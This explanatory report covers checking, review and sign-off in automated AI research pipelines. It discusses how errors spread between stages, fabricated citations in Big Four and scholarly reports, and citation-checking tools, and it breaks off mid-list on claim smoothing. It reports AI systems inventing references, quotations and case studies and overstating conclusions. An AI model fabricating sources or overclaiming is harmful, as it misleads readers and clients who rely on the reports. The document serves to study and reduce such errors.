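# Verification, Review and Sign-off in Automated AI Research and Reporting

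## What is an automated research pipeline, and where do its checks sit?

An automated research pipeline is a chain of software steps that turns a question into a finished document, such as a market report, a literature review or a scientific paper. Large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, carry out most of the steps. They run as agents, which means they call tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter and use the results to choose the next step. A person normally sets the question and receives the document, but how much people do in between varies considerably between systems.

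A deep research agent searches many sources and writes a cited report. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides such an agent into four parts: a planner that splits the question into smaller queries, a component that fetches material, a memory that stores and prunes interim findings, and a writer that produces the answer with its sources. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) limits the agent to three actions: searching the web, fetching a page and stopping. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes a commercial product in which the user can edit the proposed plan, follow the run and interrupt it. The finished report includes links "so you can verify the information".

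An autonomous research system carries out several stages of research, usually including experiments, and chooses its own next steps. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, which generates research ideas, writes code, runs experiments, plots the data, drafts the manuscript and then reviews it. *Agon* (2026), which describes a later system, credits The AI Scientist with the template that most others follow. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts The AI Scientist's cost at roughly $15 a paper and reports that another system, FARS, produced 100 papers in 228 hours of continuous running.

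### From question to release

Systems divide the work differently. Kong and colleagues count eight stages, the last of which turns the paper into posters, slides and videos. Seven stages are enough to show where checks sit: question, search, reading, experiment, drafting, checking and release.

At the question stage, the pipeline turns a request into a plan. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that writes the plan, saves it and creates subagents that search in parallel, each with its own objective. At the search stage, the agent gets titles, addresses and short extracts, and uses them to choose which pages to open. Poor choices here are easy to overlook. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early versions of its agents preferred content farms, which are pages built to rank well in search engines, to academic PDFs that ranked lower. At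 the reading stage, the agent opens the pages and takes notes. The later stages often receive only these notes, which are far shorter than the pages.

The experiment stage is found mainly in autonomous research systems, which write code, run it and log the output. Drafting turns notes and results into prose. Anthropic's system adds citations only after drafting, when a separate agent searches the collected documents for a passage for each claim in the finished report. Checking compares the draft with the evidence or produces an opinion on the draft. Release hands the document to a client, a journal or the public.

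*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) separates an agent's actions into those that bring in evidence from outside (searching and reading) and those that produce material inside the system (planning, analysing and synthesising). This distinction helps in deciding where to place checks. A checker can compare a note with the page it came from, but an analysis has no such page, so the checker needs the material the agent worked from, which the pipeline may not have kept.

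### The vocabulary of checking

A claim is a single statement that someone can check on its own, such as one number or one attributed finding. Verification tests a claim against evidence such as a source, a log, a re-run or a proof. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a verification workflow in which one agent splits a text into separate points (dates, places, core figures, causes), a second plans how to test them, a third searches several sources, and a fourth marks each point as supported, refuted or doubtful. Another model then tests whether the verdict follows from the evidence. A language model that grades or checks text in this way is called a model judge. The developers built this workflow to generate training examples, not to check work before release.

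Review is a judgement, by a person or a model, on whether the work as a whole is sound and fit for its purpose. A report whose claims all pass verification can still fail review, for instance because it omits the one study that contradicts it.

A gate is a check that stops the pipeline or removes material when it fails. Many systems have a reviewer but no gate. *Agon* notes that reviewers in most earlier systems can criticise a manuscript but cannot block its release. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, arguing that an outside check leaves the result unchanged if it arrives as a comment after the system has moved on.

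A provenance record is a stored link from a claim to the source, log line or file that supports it. NVIDIA's *Deep Researcher Agent* documentation describes a simple example. During research, the software records every address that the search tools return, and this list serves as the provenance record. Once the report is complete, a gate compares each citation with the list, deletes any without a match and logs the reason.

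In sign-off, a named person or body approves release and accepts responsibility for it. In *Paper Pilot* (2026), a system for writing manuscripts in the applied sciences, the manuscript's owner must approve the scope, literature, method, evidence and claims before the work may proceed, and must also approve the final release. An unsupported number, a missing citation detail or a leftover placeholder blocks release. Approving a step is still separate from accepting responsibility for the whole, and other professions separate the two further. Auditors, for example, use an engagement quality review, a second examination by someone outside the team.

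### Four questions about one claim

People who ask whether a report is "accurate" may be asking whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, whether the claim is true, or whether the claim matters.

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) sets a Chain-of-Evidence standard under which every claim must trace back to a recorded source. It requires that a cited work exist in a scholarly database and that its content be consistent with the description of it. NVIDIA's gate checks only whether the cited address turned up during the run, so a citation to a real page can pass even if the page contradicts the sentence citing it. NVIDIA's documentation describes removing a failed citation and renumbering the rest, but it doesn't mention removing the sentence that relied on the citation.

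Evaluations most often confuse whether sources support a claim with whether the claim is true. Anthropic's model judge scores "factual accuracy", which the company defines as whether claims match sources. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* rates reports on grounding in the collected evidence, consistency across sources and completeness, so a report based on mistaken sources that agree with one another could score well on all three. The subtitle of *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, "Misleading Knowledge Induces False Conclusions", describes this problem. A true claim can also lack support, for example if it cites a paper that does not exist.

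Software has the least to compare a claim with when it checks whether the claim matters, which depends on what the reader needs and what the field already knows. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) separates novelty as judged, where a panel or a model rates an idea as new, from novelty as valid, where testing shows the idea to be new and true. Only nine of the 24 runnable systems it examined reported any method for checking novelty.

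### Why early errors spread

Each stage uses the output of the previous one, so a flawed literature summary biases the experiment, and the experiment's results go into the manuscript. Meng and colleagues point out that the manuscript then looks coherent because the same error runs through every section. Internal consistency is therefore no evidence against an inherited mistake, though readers tend to take it as a good sign.

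Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tried to measure the effect. They had four agents in sequence (researcher, analyst, writer, reviewer) answer 140 questions about company filings, and planted 346 wrong numbers in the researcher's output. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's text. In their example, a false cost figure becomes a growth rate, then a sentence about supply chain trouble, which the reviewer approves without access to the filings. GPT-4o, also judging without the filings, flagged 72.0% of the planted errors in the first agent's text and 50.9% in the last agent's. The detection rate of a number-matching program that held the correct values fell from 91.9% to 67.1%. Part of that fall may have occurred because some errors were no longer in the text to be flagged. In a separate run without checks, about four in ten of the planted values no longer appeared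 in the final report.

The separate run compared check placements: 60.7% of the planted errors survived to the end with no checks, 58.4% with one check at the end, and 16.2% with the same check at every handoff. The end check could flag errors but not correct them, so its poor result is due in large part to the design, and a pipeline that sends the draft back for revision should probably do better. There is stronger evidence for checking at the first handoff, where the check caught 75.4% of the errors, compared with 76.9% for all three handoff checks together.

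Singh and Pawar also offer a formula that estimates an error's chance of surviving by multiplying its chances of escaping each gate. This gives 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893, or about 10.6%, against the 16.2% that they measured. The last factor is questionable because it counts all 346 planted errors, although only 24.6% of them were still in the text when the third gate ran. That gate flagged roughly four in ten of the remaining errors, far more than the one in ten that the formula implies. The planted errors were also large, mostly 15 to 40% off, and came from a single field, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. The direction of the result is plausible elsewhere, but the rates should not be applied to other settings.

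Passing on more context does not clearly solve the problem. In the design that *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) studies, every agent receives the original request and all earlier outputs, so it can refine them but is also exposed to every earlier mistake. Errors in the plan may be the most harmful. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) traced the vast majority of unrecoverable failures to a flawed plan in the first step. How often the planner introduced an error depended heavily on the task. With GPT-4o as planner, it happened in 11% of coding cases and 40% of cases on AgiEval, a set of exam questions.

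### While writing, after the draft, after publication

Checks that run while a report is being produced can use the raw material directly. In *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026), a verifier checks the planning, research and writing stages. It applies fixed rules to matters such as citations, uses a model to judge depth and consistency, and can reject a plan before any search begins. ScientistOne, built by Meng and colleagues, first writes an outline in which every factual claim has a tag pointing to a log line, a score file or a reference. Software checks these tags before the system writes the prose. Such early checks work well for misread numbers and invented references, but they cannot catch errors that arise later. Meng and colleagues run a second check on the draft because paraphrase, rounding and misplaced citations introduce new errors.

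Once the draft is complete, a checker can read the whole document and find contradictions between sections, overstated claims and gaps, but it can't consult evidence that nobody stored. The checker may also not be independent of the writer. Wang and colleagues, who argue a position and chose their cases to examine it, coded 21 systems and found that 15 relied for validation on self-review, on models of the same family or on benchmark scores. A model reviewing its own work or that of a related model may share the writer's blind spots, so its agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. As a counter-example, they cite CRISPR-GPT, a system for designing gene-editing experiments that requires an expert's sign-off at critical points. Many commercial tools leave the last review to the customer. OpenAI's user guide *Deep research*, for example, tells users to validate key claims and inspect citations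 once the report is ready.

After publication, people outside the pipeline can repeat the work, test it against other data and notice errors in a source that comparing the draft with that source would not reveal. Ding and colleagues cite A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that reported dozens of new inorganic compounds and whose identification of them later came under scrutiny. By the time outsiders find an error, some readers may have acted on the claim. Reviewers also need random seeds or execution traces to reproduce a run. Of the 24 systems in the survey, 83% released code but only 38% released seeds or traces.

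### An invented sentence, stage by stage

The study and figures in this example are invented. An autonomous research system finds a study, recalculates the result from its published data and writes, "Closing a street to through traffic lowered nitrogen dioxide there by 18% (Marlow and Idris, 2024)." The study's sensors, on twelve streets in one city, recorded an average fall from 50 to 41 micrograms per cubic metre, or 18%. Each row of the table covers one thing that could go wrong.

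| Stage | Error that enters | Check that would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The plan covers the closed streets and leaves out the streets to which the traffic moved. | A person reads the plan before the search starts. Checks of the source and the number pass, because the sentence is correct. |
| Search | The agent finds no study, and the model supplies authors, year and title from memory. | A lookup in a scholarly database, or a match against the record of fetched pages. |
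| Reading | The agent mistakes the later reading, 41, for a percentage and notes a fall of 41%. | A comparison of the note with the passage, before the note goes to the next stage. |
| Experiment | The code divides the fall by the later reading (9 out of 41) and logs 22%. | A second calculation, written independently. A comparison of draft and log passes, because both contain 22%. |
| Drafting | "Lowered nitrogen dioxide there" becomes "lowers nitrogen dioxide in cities". | A model judge or a person compares the finished sentence with the study. The number and the reference pass. |
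| Checking | A model judge marks the sentence as doubtful, and the draft goes forward with the comment attached. | A gate that holds the draft until someone settles the doubt. |
| Release | The owner approves the document, and a late edit brings back an old, wrong figure. | Sign-off on one fixed version, which any later edit cancels. |

Suppose the sentence correctly reports the 18% fall. If the legal limit in the invented city is 40 micrograms, the closed streets still exceed it on average, so the figure, though true and well sourced, is little help to a council that wants to know whether closure would bring them within the law. Review should catch that problem. Suppose next that in 2026 Marlow and Idris discover a fault in their sensors and correct the fall to 11%. A pipeline that had only their study and its data could not have found the fault, though a second set of measurements might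 have raised doubt. The owner now has to find every document that repeats the old figure. If there is a provenance record, the owner can search it for the study.

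## What errors have reached published reports, and how common are they?

Mistakes like those in the invented street example have appeared in real reports. In 2025 and 2026, outsiders found false references and unsupported claims in reports from all of the Big Four accounting and consulting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). These cases show which errors get through but not how often, because nobody drew a random sample of consultancy reports. The large error counts cover scholarly papers, where references follow a standard form and databases list most genuine works.

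### Reports sold to governments

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte for A$440,000 to review the automated system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The department published the 237-page report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor there, with a book he had never heard of and whose title was outside her field. According to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, he found up to 20 errors, including references to papers that do not exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Rudge considered the quotation the most serious error because the report was in effect an audit of the department's compliance with the law.

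Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were incorrect, supplied a revised version and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. Raconteur magazine, in an article about invented citations, later gave the refund as A$440,000, the price of the whole contract. In the revised version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that runs OpenAI's models. Mint's *Deloitte's AI blunder in Australia should caution early adopters of this tech* names the model as GPT-4o. Deloitte has not admitted that the tool caused the errors, and it did not respond when the Associated Press asked whether AI had generated them.

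A second Deloitte case followed in November 2025. The firm's health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador runs to 526 pages and cost the Canadian province nearly C$1.6 million. *The Independent*, a local news outlet, found that the plan cited papers that do not exist, some credited to real researchers who had never worked together. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) recounts that the plan used such papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness. Deloitte Canada denied writing the plan with AI, but said it had used AI selectively to support "a small number of research citations", which it was correcting.

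Both times the firm maintained that its findings and recommendations stood. That may be true if they rested on other evidence, but it doesn't explain why the references were included. Rudge says the authors cited his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy" without reading it. The firm's defence is weaker in the Canadian case, where the invented papers supported part of the analysis.

### Reports published to attract clients

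The other three firms' reports were marketing material. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, automatically scans consultancies' public reports and publishes its findings one investigation at a time.

In May 2026, GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined *Points of Attack*, a 44-page EY Canada report on loyalty scheme fraud credited to two partners and a senior manager. According to Raconteur, GPTZero rated 16 of the report's 27 citations as nonexistent and another four as possibly absent from the web. Information Age reported that EY Canada withdrew the report and said it was reviewing how the report came to be published. The firm also told reporters that the study was not connected to any client project, according to The Indian Express.

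A month later GPTZero checked the citations in *Total Experience*, KPMG's October 2025 report on customer service and AI agents. It judged that only five of the 45 pointed accurately to a real source, though it noted a wrong year or author in three of those five. Of the rest, 28 had altered titles or other false details and 12 were too vague to trace. The case studies contained more damaging errors. UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all disputed what KPMG had written about their use of AI, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*. KPMG took the report down.

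GPTZero examined four PwC Middle East reports from 2024 to 2026 and found only four citations that met its definition of a fake. Unsupported claims were the larger problem. In one report, PwC wrote that Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia were using Citizen Pulse, its framework for analysing public feedback, but none of the cited pages mentions it. GPTZero concluded that PwC had apparently invented the product. That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence, since GPTZero also found that PwC Australia had run surveys under the same name. PwC told the Financial Times, in an article that The Irish Times republished, that it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations".

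GPTZero has a commercial interest in these findings, and its investigations end by inviting readers to try its product. The Financial Times verified the KPMG and PwC findings, and a GPTZero employee checked the EY results by hand, so the central facts do not depend on software alone. Some of the decisions to label references as hallucinated are less certain. In the EY investigation, GPTZero applied that label to one reference because its web address was dead, while conceding that the publisher might have removed the article. GPTZero's two later investigations use a definition of hallucinated references that excludes dead addresses.

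Only the two Deloitte firms admitted using AI. GPTZero inferred AI use at EY, KPMG and PwC from the scores of its own text detector and from kinds of error that people rarely make. One PwC footnote contained a web address with a ChatGPT tracking tag, which is good evidence that someone took the link from ChatGPT but does not establish who wrote the text. The AI Incident Database's entry on the KPMG report, *Incident 1563* (2026), lists the AI system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

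GPTZero rejected 15 of the 89 sources in a report on AI in Africa that Accenture wrote with academics. Accenture blamed human error and disputed that the rejected sources showed AI had written the text. Dagens PS's *Pinsamt för hela konsultbranschen* notes that GPTZero accepts its analysis does not prove AI wrote it.

### Six kinds of error

The Big Four cases contain six kinds of error, and each calls for a different comparison.

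| Error | Example | Comparison that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | PwC cited a study of electric vehicles and air quality in Riyadh that GPTZero could not find in the named journal. | The reference with a catalogue of published works |
| Real source, wrong details | KPMG named Salesforce as the author of a survey that YouGov had produced for it, and changed the title. | Each detail with the source itself |
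| Real source that does not support the claim | PwC gave China 13 million public charging points for electric cars. The cited report has 3.58 million. | The sentence with the passage |
| Invented quotation | Deloitte attributed words to an Australian federal judge that the judgment does not contain. | The quoted words with the original |
| Contradiction within a report | EY valued all loyalty points at $200 billion on one page, and unredeemed points alone at $200 billion on another. | The report's figures with one another |
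| Weak source under a respected name | EY cited a McKinsey report that does not exist. The same reference had appeared six months earlier on a little-known financial technology site. | The claim with its earliest traceable source |

A reader can catch EY's contradiction without opening any source. EY wrote that 30 to 50% of points go unused, so $200 billion of unredeemed points would imply a total of at least $400 billion. The last kind of error is harder to spot because each republication adds a more trusted name. GPTZero found that EY's report had been picked up in a *Canberra Times* article carried by more than 60 Australian newspapers, and in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity.

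GPTZero's ratings of the KPMG citations also suggest that a checker who confirms only that references are real would miss many unsupported claims, although the numbers are small and the ratings are one company's. GPTZero found a likely source for 33 of the 45 citations. Twelve of those sources supported the claim, seven supported it in part and 14 did not support it. Of the five references that GPTZero rated as genuine, only one led to a source that fully supported the claim. Of the 16 that it rated as hallucinated, generally because the title and other details were wrong, six still led to a source that supported the claim.

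### Fabricated citations in scholarly papers

Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter in the medical journal *The Lancet*, count a reference as fabricated if its title matches no existing publication. Their automated system scanned 2.47 million papers from PubMed Central, an open archive of biomedical articles, covering January 2023 to mid-February 2026. HealthDay (2026) reports that it checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed number, which identifies a particular article, and excluded the remaining 23%. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes the method and says that references with a DOI, another type of identifier, also qualified. The system looked up the identifier, compared the record with the reference, searched for the title in four databases and filtered out false alarms. The researchers used AI to tell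 invented titles from abbreviated ones and validated results by hand.

The Decoder reports that the system flagged 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, roughly a tenfold rise. The twelvefold rise in most headlines probably counts references, not affected papers.

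The total is almost certainly too low. A reference to a nonexistent paper will often have no valid identifier, so the excluded 23% probably contains many of the fabrications. The trend is more reliable than the total because the researchers examined every year the same way, although the 2026 figure covers a short period. The letter also lists paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) and deliberate misconduct as possible causes, so not every case involves AI.

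Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated a total without deciding which individual references were false. They extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central and on three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN), which host papers that have not necessarily passed peer review. A title search in two large indexes matched 95.1% of the references. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, then removed entries that were not academic references, and a second attempt at reading the titles cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. A Google Scholar search cleared some of the rest. Some references had always gone unmatched because of formatting faults or obscure sources. The team therefore treated the rate before language models came into wide use as a baseline and attributed the later excess to invented references:

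estimated fabrications = (unmatched rate − baseline rate) × number of references

By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. The much-quoted figure of 146,932 false references is an estimate for the whole of 2025, not a count of identified references, and it assumes that the trend up to August continued until December. Nearly two thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, where the team examined one recent paper in ten and evidently scaled up the result.

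The method can overcount or undercount fabricated references. Any other change since 2022 that made references harder to match would inflate the excess, though Zhao and colleagues show that the excess is larger in subfields where authors appear to use language models more (correlation 0.44). The search detects only invented titles, so it misses real titles with false authors. It also accepts a title that several other papers have cited, even if no record of the work exists. A fabricated reference can therefore count as genuine once several papers have copied it, and the team found a growing number of such entries in Google Scholar.

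The two studies give very different rates for PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues report about one reference in 370 for August 2025, while Topaz and colleagues' count works out to about one in 24,000 over their whole period. Growth over time explains only part of the gap, and the excluded references may explain much of the rest. Both studies find a steep rise, which is better established than any particular rate.

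Smaller studies show how much an automatically generated list of suspect references can shrink when people check it. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) began with 464 suspect references in computing education papers and confirmed 30 by hand, in 14 papers. Confirmed cases at that field's main symposium rose from three in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. Commercial accuracy figures also need caution. GPTZero states that its tool catches 99 of every 100 flawed citations, but concedes a higher rate of false alarms because the tool flags anything it cannot verify online.

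### Why reviewers missed the errors

The firms have disclosed almost nothing about any checking of the references in their reports. KPMG said it expects staff to use "human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources", the accountancy news site Going Concern reported. PwC Middle East said it expects its people to follow its quality control processes, and EY Canada referred to its commitment to the responsible use of AI. All three described their rules but did not say who checked the references, against what, or whether anyone did. The Deloitte firms did not explain this in their reported statements either. GPTZero suspects that nobody at KPMG did any checking, but it is guessing from the finished report.

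Consultancies often cite only a title, a publisher and a year, which may have made checking harder. GPTZero's specialist could not identify the source of 12 of KPMG's 45 references, and an internal reviewer with only the finished text would have had the same difficulty.

Zhao and colleagues found that 30,981 manuscripts rejected by arXiv's moderators contained a much higher share of invented references than accepted papers did. But the team estimates that 78.8% of all invented references got past the moderators, whose job does not include auditing reference lists. Of the invented references in a set of bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% were still in the published journal version. That figure may be somewhat high, since some references that the search failed to match could be real works that authors rightly kept.

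The false references are also thinly spread. Most of the growth came from papers in which at most a tenth of the references were unmatched, and spot checks work poorly on such papers. If one of a paper's 40 references is invented, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a one in eight chance of finding it.

In each of the Big Four cases that Dagens PS lists, someone outside the firm discovered the errors. Mistakes that a firm corrects before release never become public, so outsiders cannot tell whether internal reviewers catch most errors or only a few.

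## How can a pipeline check that a source exists and supports the claim?

False references are scattered thinly among real ones, so a pipeline needs to check every citation, which people seldom have time to do. Software can do most of this checking in a fixed order. It splits the report into claims, pairs each claim with its citation, looks up the reference in scholarly databases and compares the details. It then fetches the text, finds the relevant passage and assesses whether the passage supports the claim, then keeps, repairs or deletes the claim. The best published checker catches most false references. Assessing support is harder, and the evidence on how well software does it comes from small tests or from ratings by other models.

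### Pairing claims with citations

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, built at PwC in the United States, that pairs citations with sentences without using a language model. Deep research agents often write in Markdown, a plain-text format in which links and headings follow fixed patterns, so the program can recognise citations by their form. It splits the text into sentences and attaches each citation to the sentences it appears to cover. It produces the same pairs every time it runs on the same report.

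When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the preceding sentences without a citation. Writers often intend one reference to cover several sentences, but some of those sentences may be the writer's own comments, which no source would contain. The program also tests each citation separately, so if a sentence cites two sources and each supports half of it, both citations may fail.

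*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), a test developed at JPMorganChase for AI-written investment research, used GPT-5 to extract the claims instead. A model can divide a sentence that makes several claims. For example, the invented sentence about street closures contains the claims that nitrogen dioxide fell, that it fell by 18%, and that the closure caused the fall. A study might support the first two but not the third. However, a model can also drop a qualification or skip a claim, and skipped claims don't get checked. The benchmark's pipeline extracted an average of 19 to 27 claims per report, depending on the agent, probably far fewer than the reports made.

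### Looking up the reference

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous research system of the same name that has a four-layer reference check. The system looks up the DOI in Crossref, a registry of scholarly identifiers, searches for a similar title in the OpenAlex catalogue and looks up any arXiv number. It uses Semantic Scholar, another catalogue, as a last resort. A language model then assesses each reference's relevance and labels it verified, suspicious or hallucinated, and the system removes any labelled hallucinated. Liu and colleagues give no accuracy figure for this check. They tested the system with verification switched off, but they counted invented numbers, not invented references.

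*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a citation checker and a test of its accuracy. A model extracts the title, authors, venue and identifiers of each reference from the page. The checker compares these details with references it has already verified, then searches the web and opens the top results. If the reference is still unconfirmed, it consults Google Scholar, publishers' pages and DOI records. The checker can accept a reference at any of these stages but can reject one only at the last.

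The rules for matching a citation to a database record matter as much as the choice of database. For scholarly works, CiteAudit requires every word of the title to match, ignoring only case, punctuation, spacing and hyphens. It is more lenient about authors, accepting initials and shortened lists if the surnames agree, and it allows a two-year difference between a preprint and the published version. It does not count an entry in another paper's bibliography as evidence that a work exists. Zhao and colleagues' search lacked this rule, so it accepted titles that several papers had copied from one another.

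AutoResearchClaw's looser title matching tolerates typing errors, but it may also accept a title in which a model has changed a key word. One of CiteAudit's shortcuts carries a similar risk. CiteAudit converts each reference into a list of numbers that represents its content, and accepts the reference without a search if its list is close enough to that of a verified reference. A reference with one altered word could pass this way.

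Shi and colleagues tested CiteAudit and several other checkers on two sets of references. For the generated set, they made 2,500 false references by altering the titles, authors or other details of real ones, and added 3,586 genuine references. The real-world set contains 467 false and 2,889 genuine references from scholarly papers and databases. In both sets, a reference to a real work counts as false if it lists the wrong authors.

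| Checker | False references caught, generated set | Genuine references flagged, generated set | False references caught, real-world set | Genuine references flagged, real-world set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |

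GPTZero's results are well below the 99 in 100 that the company advertises. It caught the same share of false references in both sets, which Shi and colleagues take as evidence that the generated errors resemble real ones. The results for genuine references do not fit this argument, because GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of them in one set and nearly half in the other. The paper does not explain the difference, but it reports that general-purpose models do not reliably search the web even when told to, so some of these verdicts may have come from memory. CiteAudit's results vary much less between the two sets, although its developers also designed the test.

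CiteAudit's precision on the real-world set was 74.9%, so about a quarter of the references it flagged were genuine. In ordinary use that proportion would be much higher, because false references made up 14% of the set and are far rarer in most papers. Suppose a checker with the same error rates examines 10,000 references, of which 39 are invented, the rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv in August 2025. It would catch about 37 of the invented references and flag more than 500 genuine ones. It would also correctly flag some references with wrong details, but most of its flags would probably still be wrong. Such a checker can help choose which references a person should look at, but a pipeline that automatically deleted every flagged reference would lose many genuine ones.

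### Finding the passage and judging support

A checker has to read a source to judge whether it supports a claim, but reading every paper in full is slow and expensive. In *DEEPSCIVERIFY*, Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026) propose starting with the abstract. A model decides whether the abstract supports the claim, contradicts it or gives too little information. The system fetches the full paper only if the abstract gives too little information. It then cuts the paper into long chunks, selects the two most similar to the claim and asks a model to judge again.

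A pipeline cannot always obtain a source's text. Of 412 papers, Sadeghi and colleagues' system found an abstract for 94.9% and the full text for 80.8%. For most of the papers without full text, it had only the abstract, which often omits methods, conditions and limitations. If a claim depends on these missing details, the pipeline should report it as unchecked, since failure to obtain a paper is not evidence against its findings.

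The system judged 86.7% of 91 test claims correctly, 4.5 points more than the strongest method that used only abstracts. That difference is about four claims, so a larger test could easily change it. The test may also be easier than real work, because its contradicted claims came from an earlier project in which GPT-3.5 negated sentences that cited a source, and real misreadings are often subtler than a plain negation.

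The abstract settled 67% of cases. This saves a lot of work, but only if the first model recognises when an abstract is not enough. Sadeghi and colleagues compared several models on 565 claims using abstracts alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked as supported 34% of the claims for which the abstract gave too little information. GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake and asked for more evidence on 33% of the claims that the abstract did support. A cautious model is the better choice for the first stage of a two-stage design, even if it scores lower on its own, because excessive caution only leads to an unnecessary look at the full paper. An overconfident model can end the check with a wrong answer.

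### How often do citations support the claims?

Onweller and colleagues checked reports by 14 models to see whether each link worked, whether the linked page was relevant to the claim, and whether it supported the specific facts. A program tested the links, and a model judge assessed relevance and support. The reports answered 130 research questions from the existing benchmarks DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp.

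| Models | Questions that produced a cited report | Links that worked | Relevant pages | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (5 models) | 83–97% | 97–99% | 84–96% | 52–77% |
| OpenAI (4 models) | 100% | 97–100% | 87–94% | 39–59% |
| Google (2 models) | 90–100% | 94–95% | 81–83% | 45–49% |
| Open-source (3 models) | 17–40% | 81–100% | 61–69% | 24–51% |

Links worked more than 94% of the time for 12 of the 14 models. How often the cited page supported the claim varied far more, from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5 among the 11 frontier models. A reader who clicks on a few citations will therefore usually find a working page on the right topic and may trust the report more than it deserves.

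Support also fell as the agents searched more. Onweller and colleagues varied the limit on two models' tool calls from 2 to 150. As the limit rose, GPT-5.4's share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The average drop, which the paper gives as 42%, was 42 percentage points, or more than half in relative terms. GPT-5.4 lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls and another 20 between 100 and 150, with little change in between.

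Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. Another possibility is that agents with more material make more detailed claims, which are harder to support. The paper gives no sample sizes for this experiment, so the exact rates are uncertain, but they fell for both models.

The judge marked a claim as failed if the page contradicted it, did not mention it or left the matter uncertain, so a score of 39% does not mean that the other 61% of claims were false. Model judges also have known biases. The paper does not name the judge model, and although the researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, they do not report how often they agreed with it.

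For the relevance test, the judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page. Onweller and colleagues mention no such limit for the support test. If there was one, claims that relied on text beyond it would have failed unfairly.

Several of the rates at which models produced a cited report, such as 83.3% and 16.7%, could not come from 130 questions but could come from 30. Each model may therefore have answered far fewer than 130 questions, in which case the results for the open-source models would rest on very few reports.

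Haque and colleagues found higher support rates for four commercial agents writing about company shares: 86.0% for OpenAI, 75.6% for Perplexity, 69.6% for Gemini and 53.2% for Grok. GPT-4.1 compared each claim with the linked page, and GPT-4o searched for the source if software could not extract the page. For all four agents, sources supported numerical claims less often than descriptive ones.

Haque and colleagues also counted claims that nobody could check because the link was inaccessible or led to a generic page or one whose content keeps changing. These made up 13.1% of Gemini's claims, in addition to the 17.3% that its sources did not support. Onweller and colleagues' scoring does not separate uncheckable claims from unsupported ones. The two studies also used different questions, models and ways of extracting claims, so their rates are not directly comparable and neither gives a general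 figure for AI-written reports.

### Conclusions that go further than the evidence

Checking one claim against one source can miss a problem that appears only when the sources are read together. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls this problem smoothing. A smoothed claim draws on several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole supports. In one of the paper's examples, a report claimed that three techniques for making AI models cheaper to run would together keep even very large models fast. The sources showed that each technique could help in particular settings, but none had tested the three together.

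Their measure, SmoothScore, works in five steps:

1. A model extracts the main conclusions from the report.
2. For each conclusion, one agent searches the cited documents for support, and another searches them for anything that limits or contradicts it.
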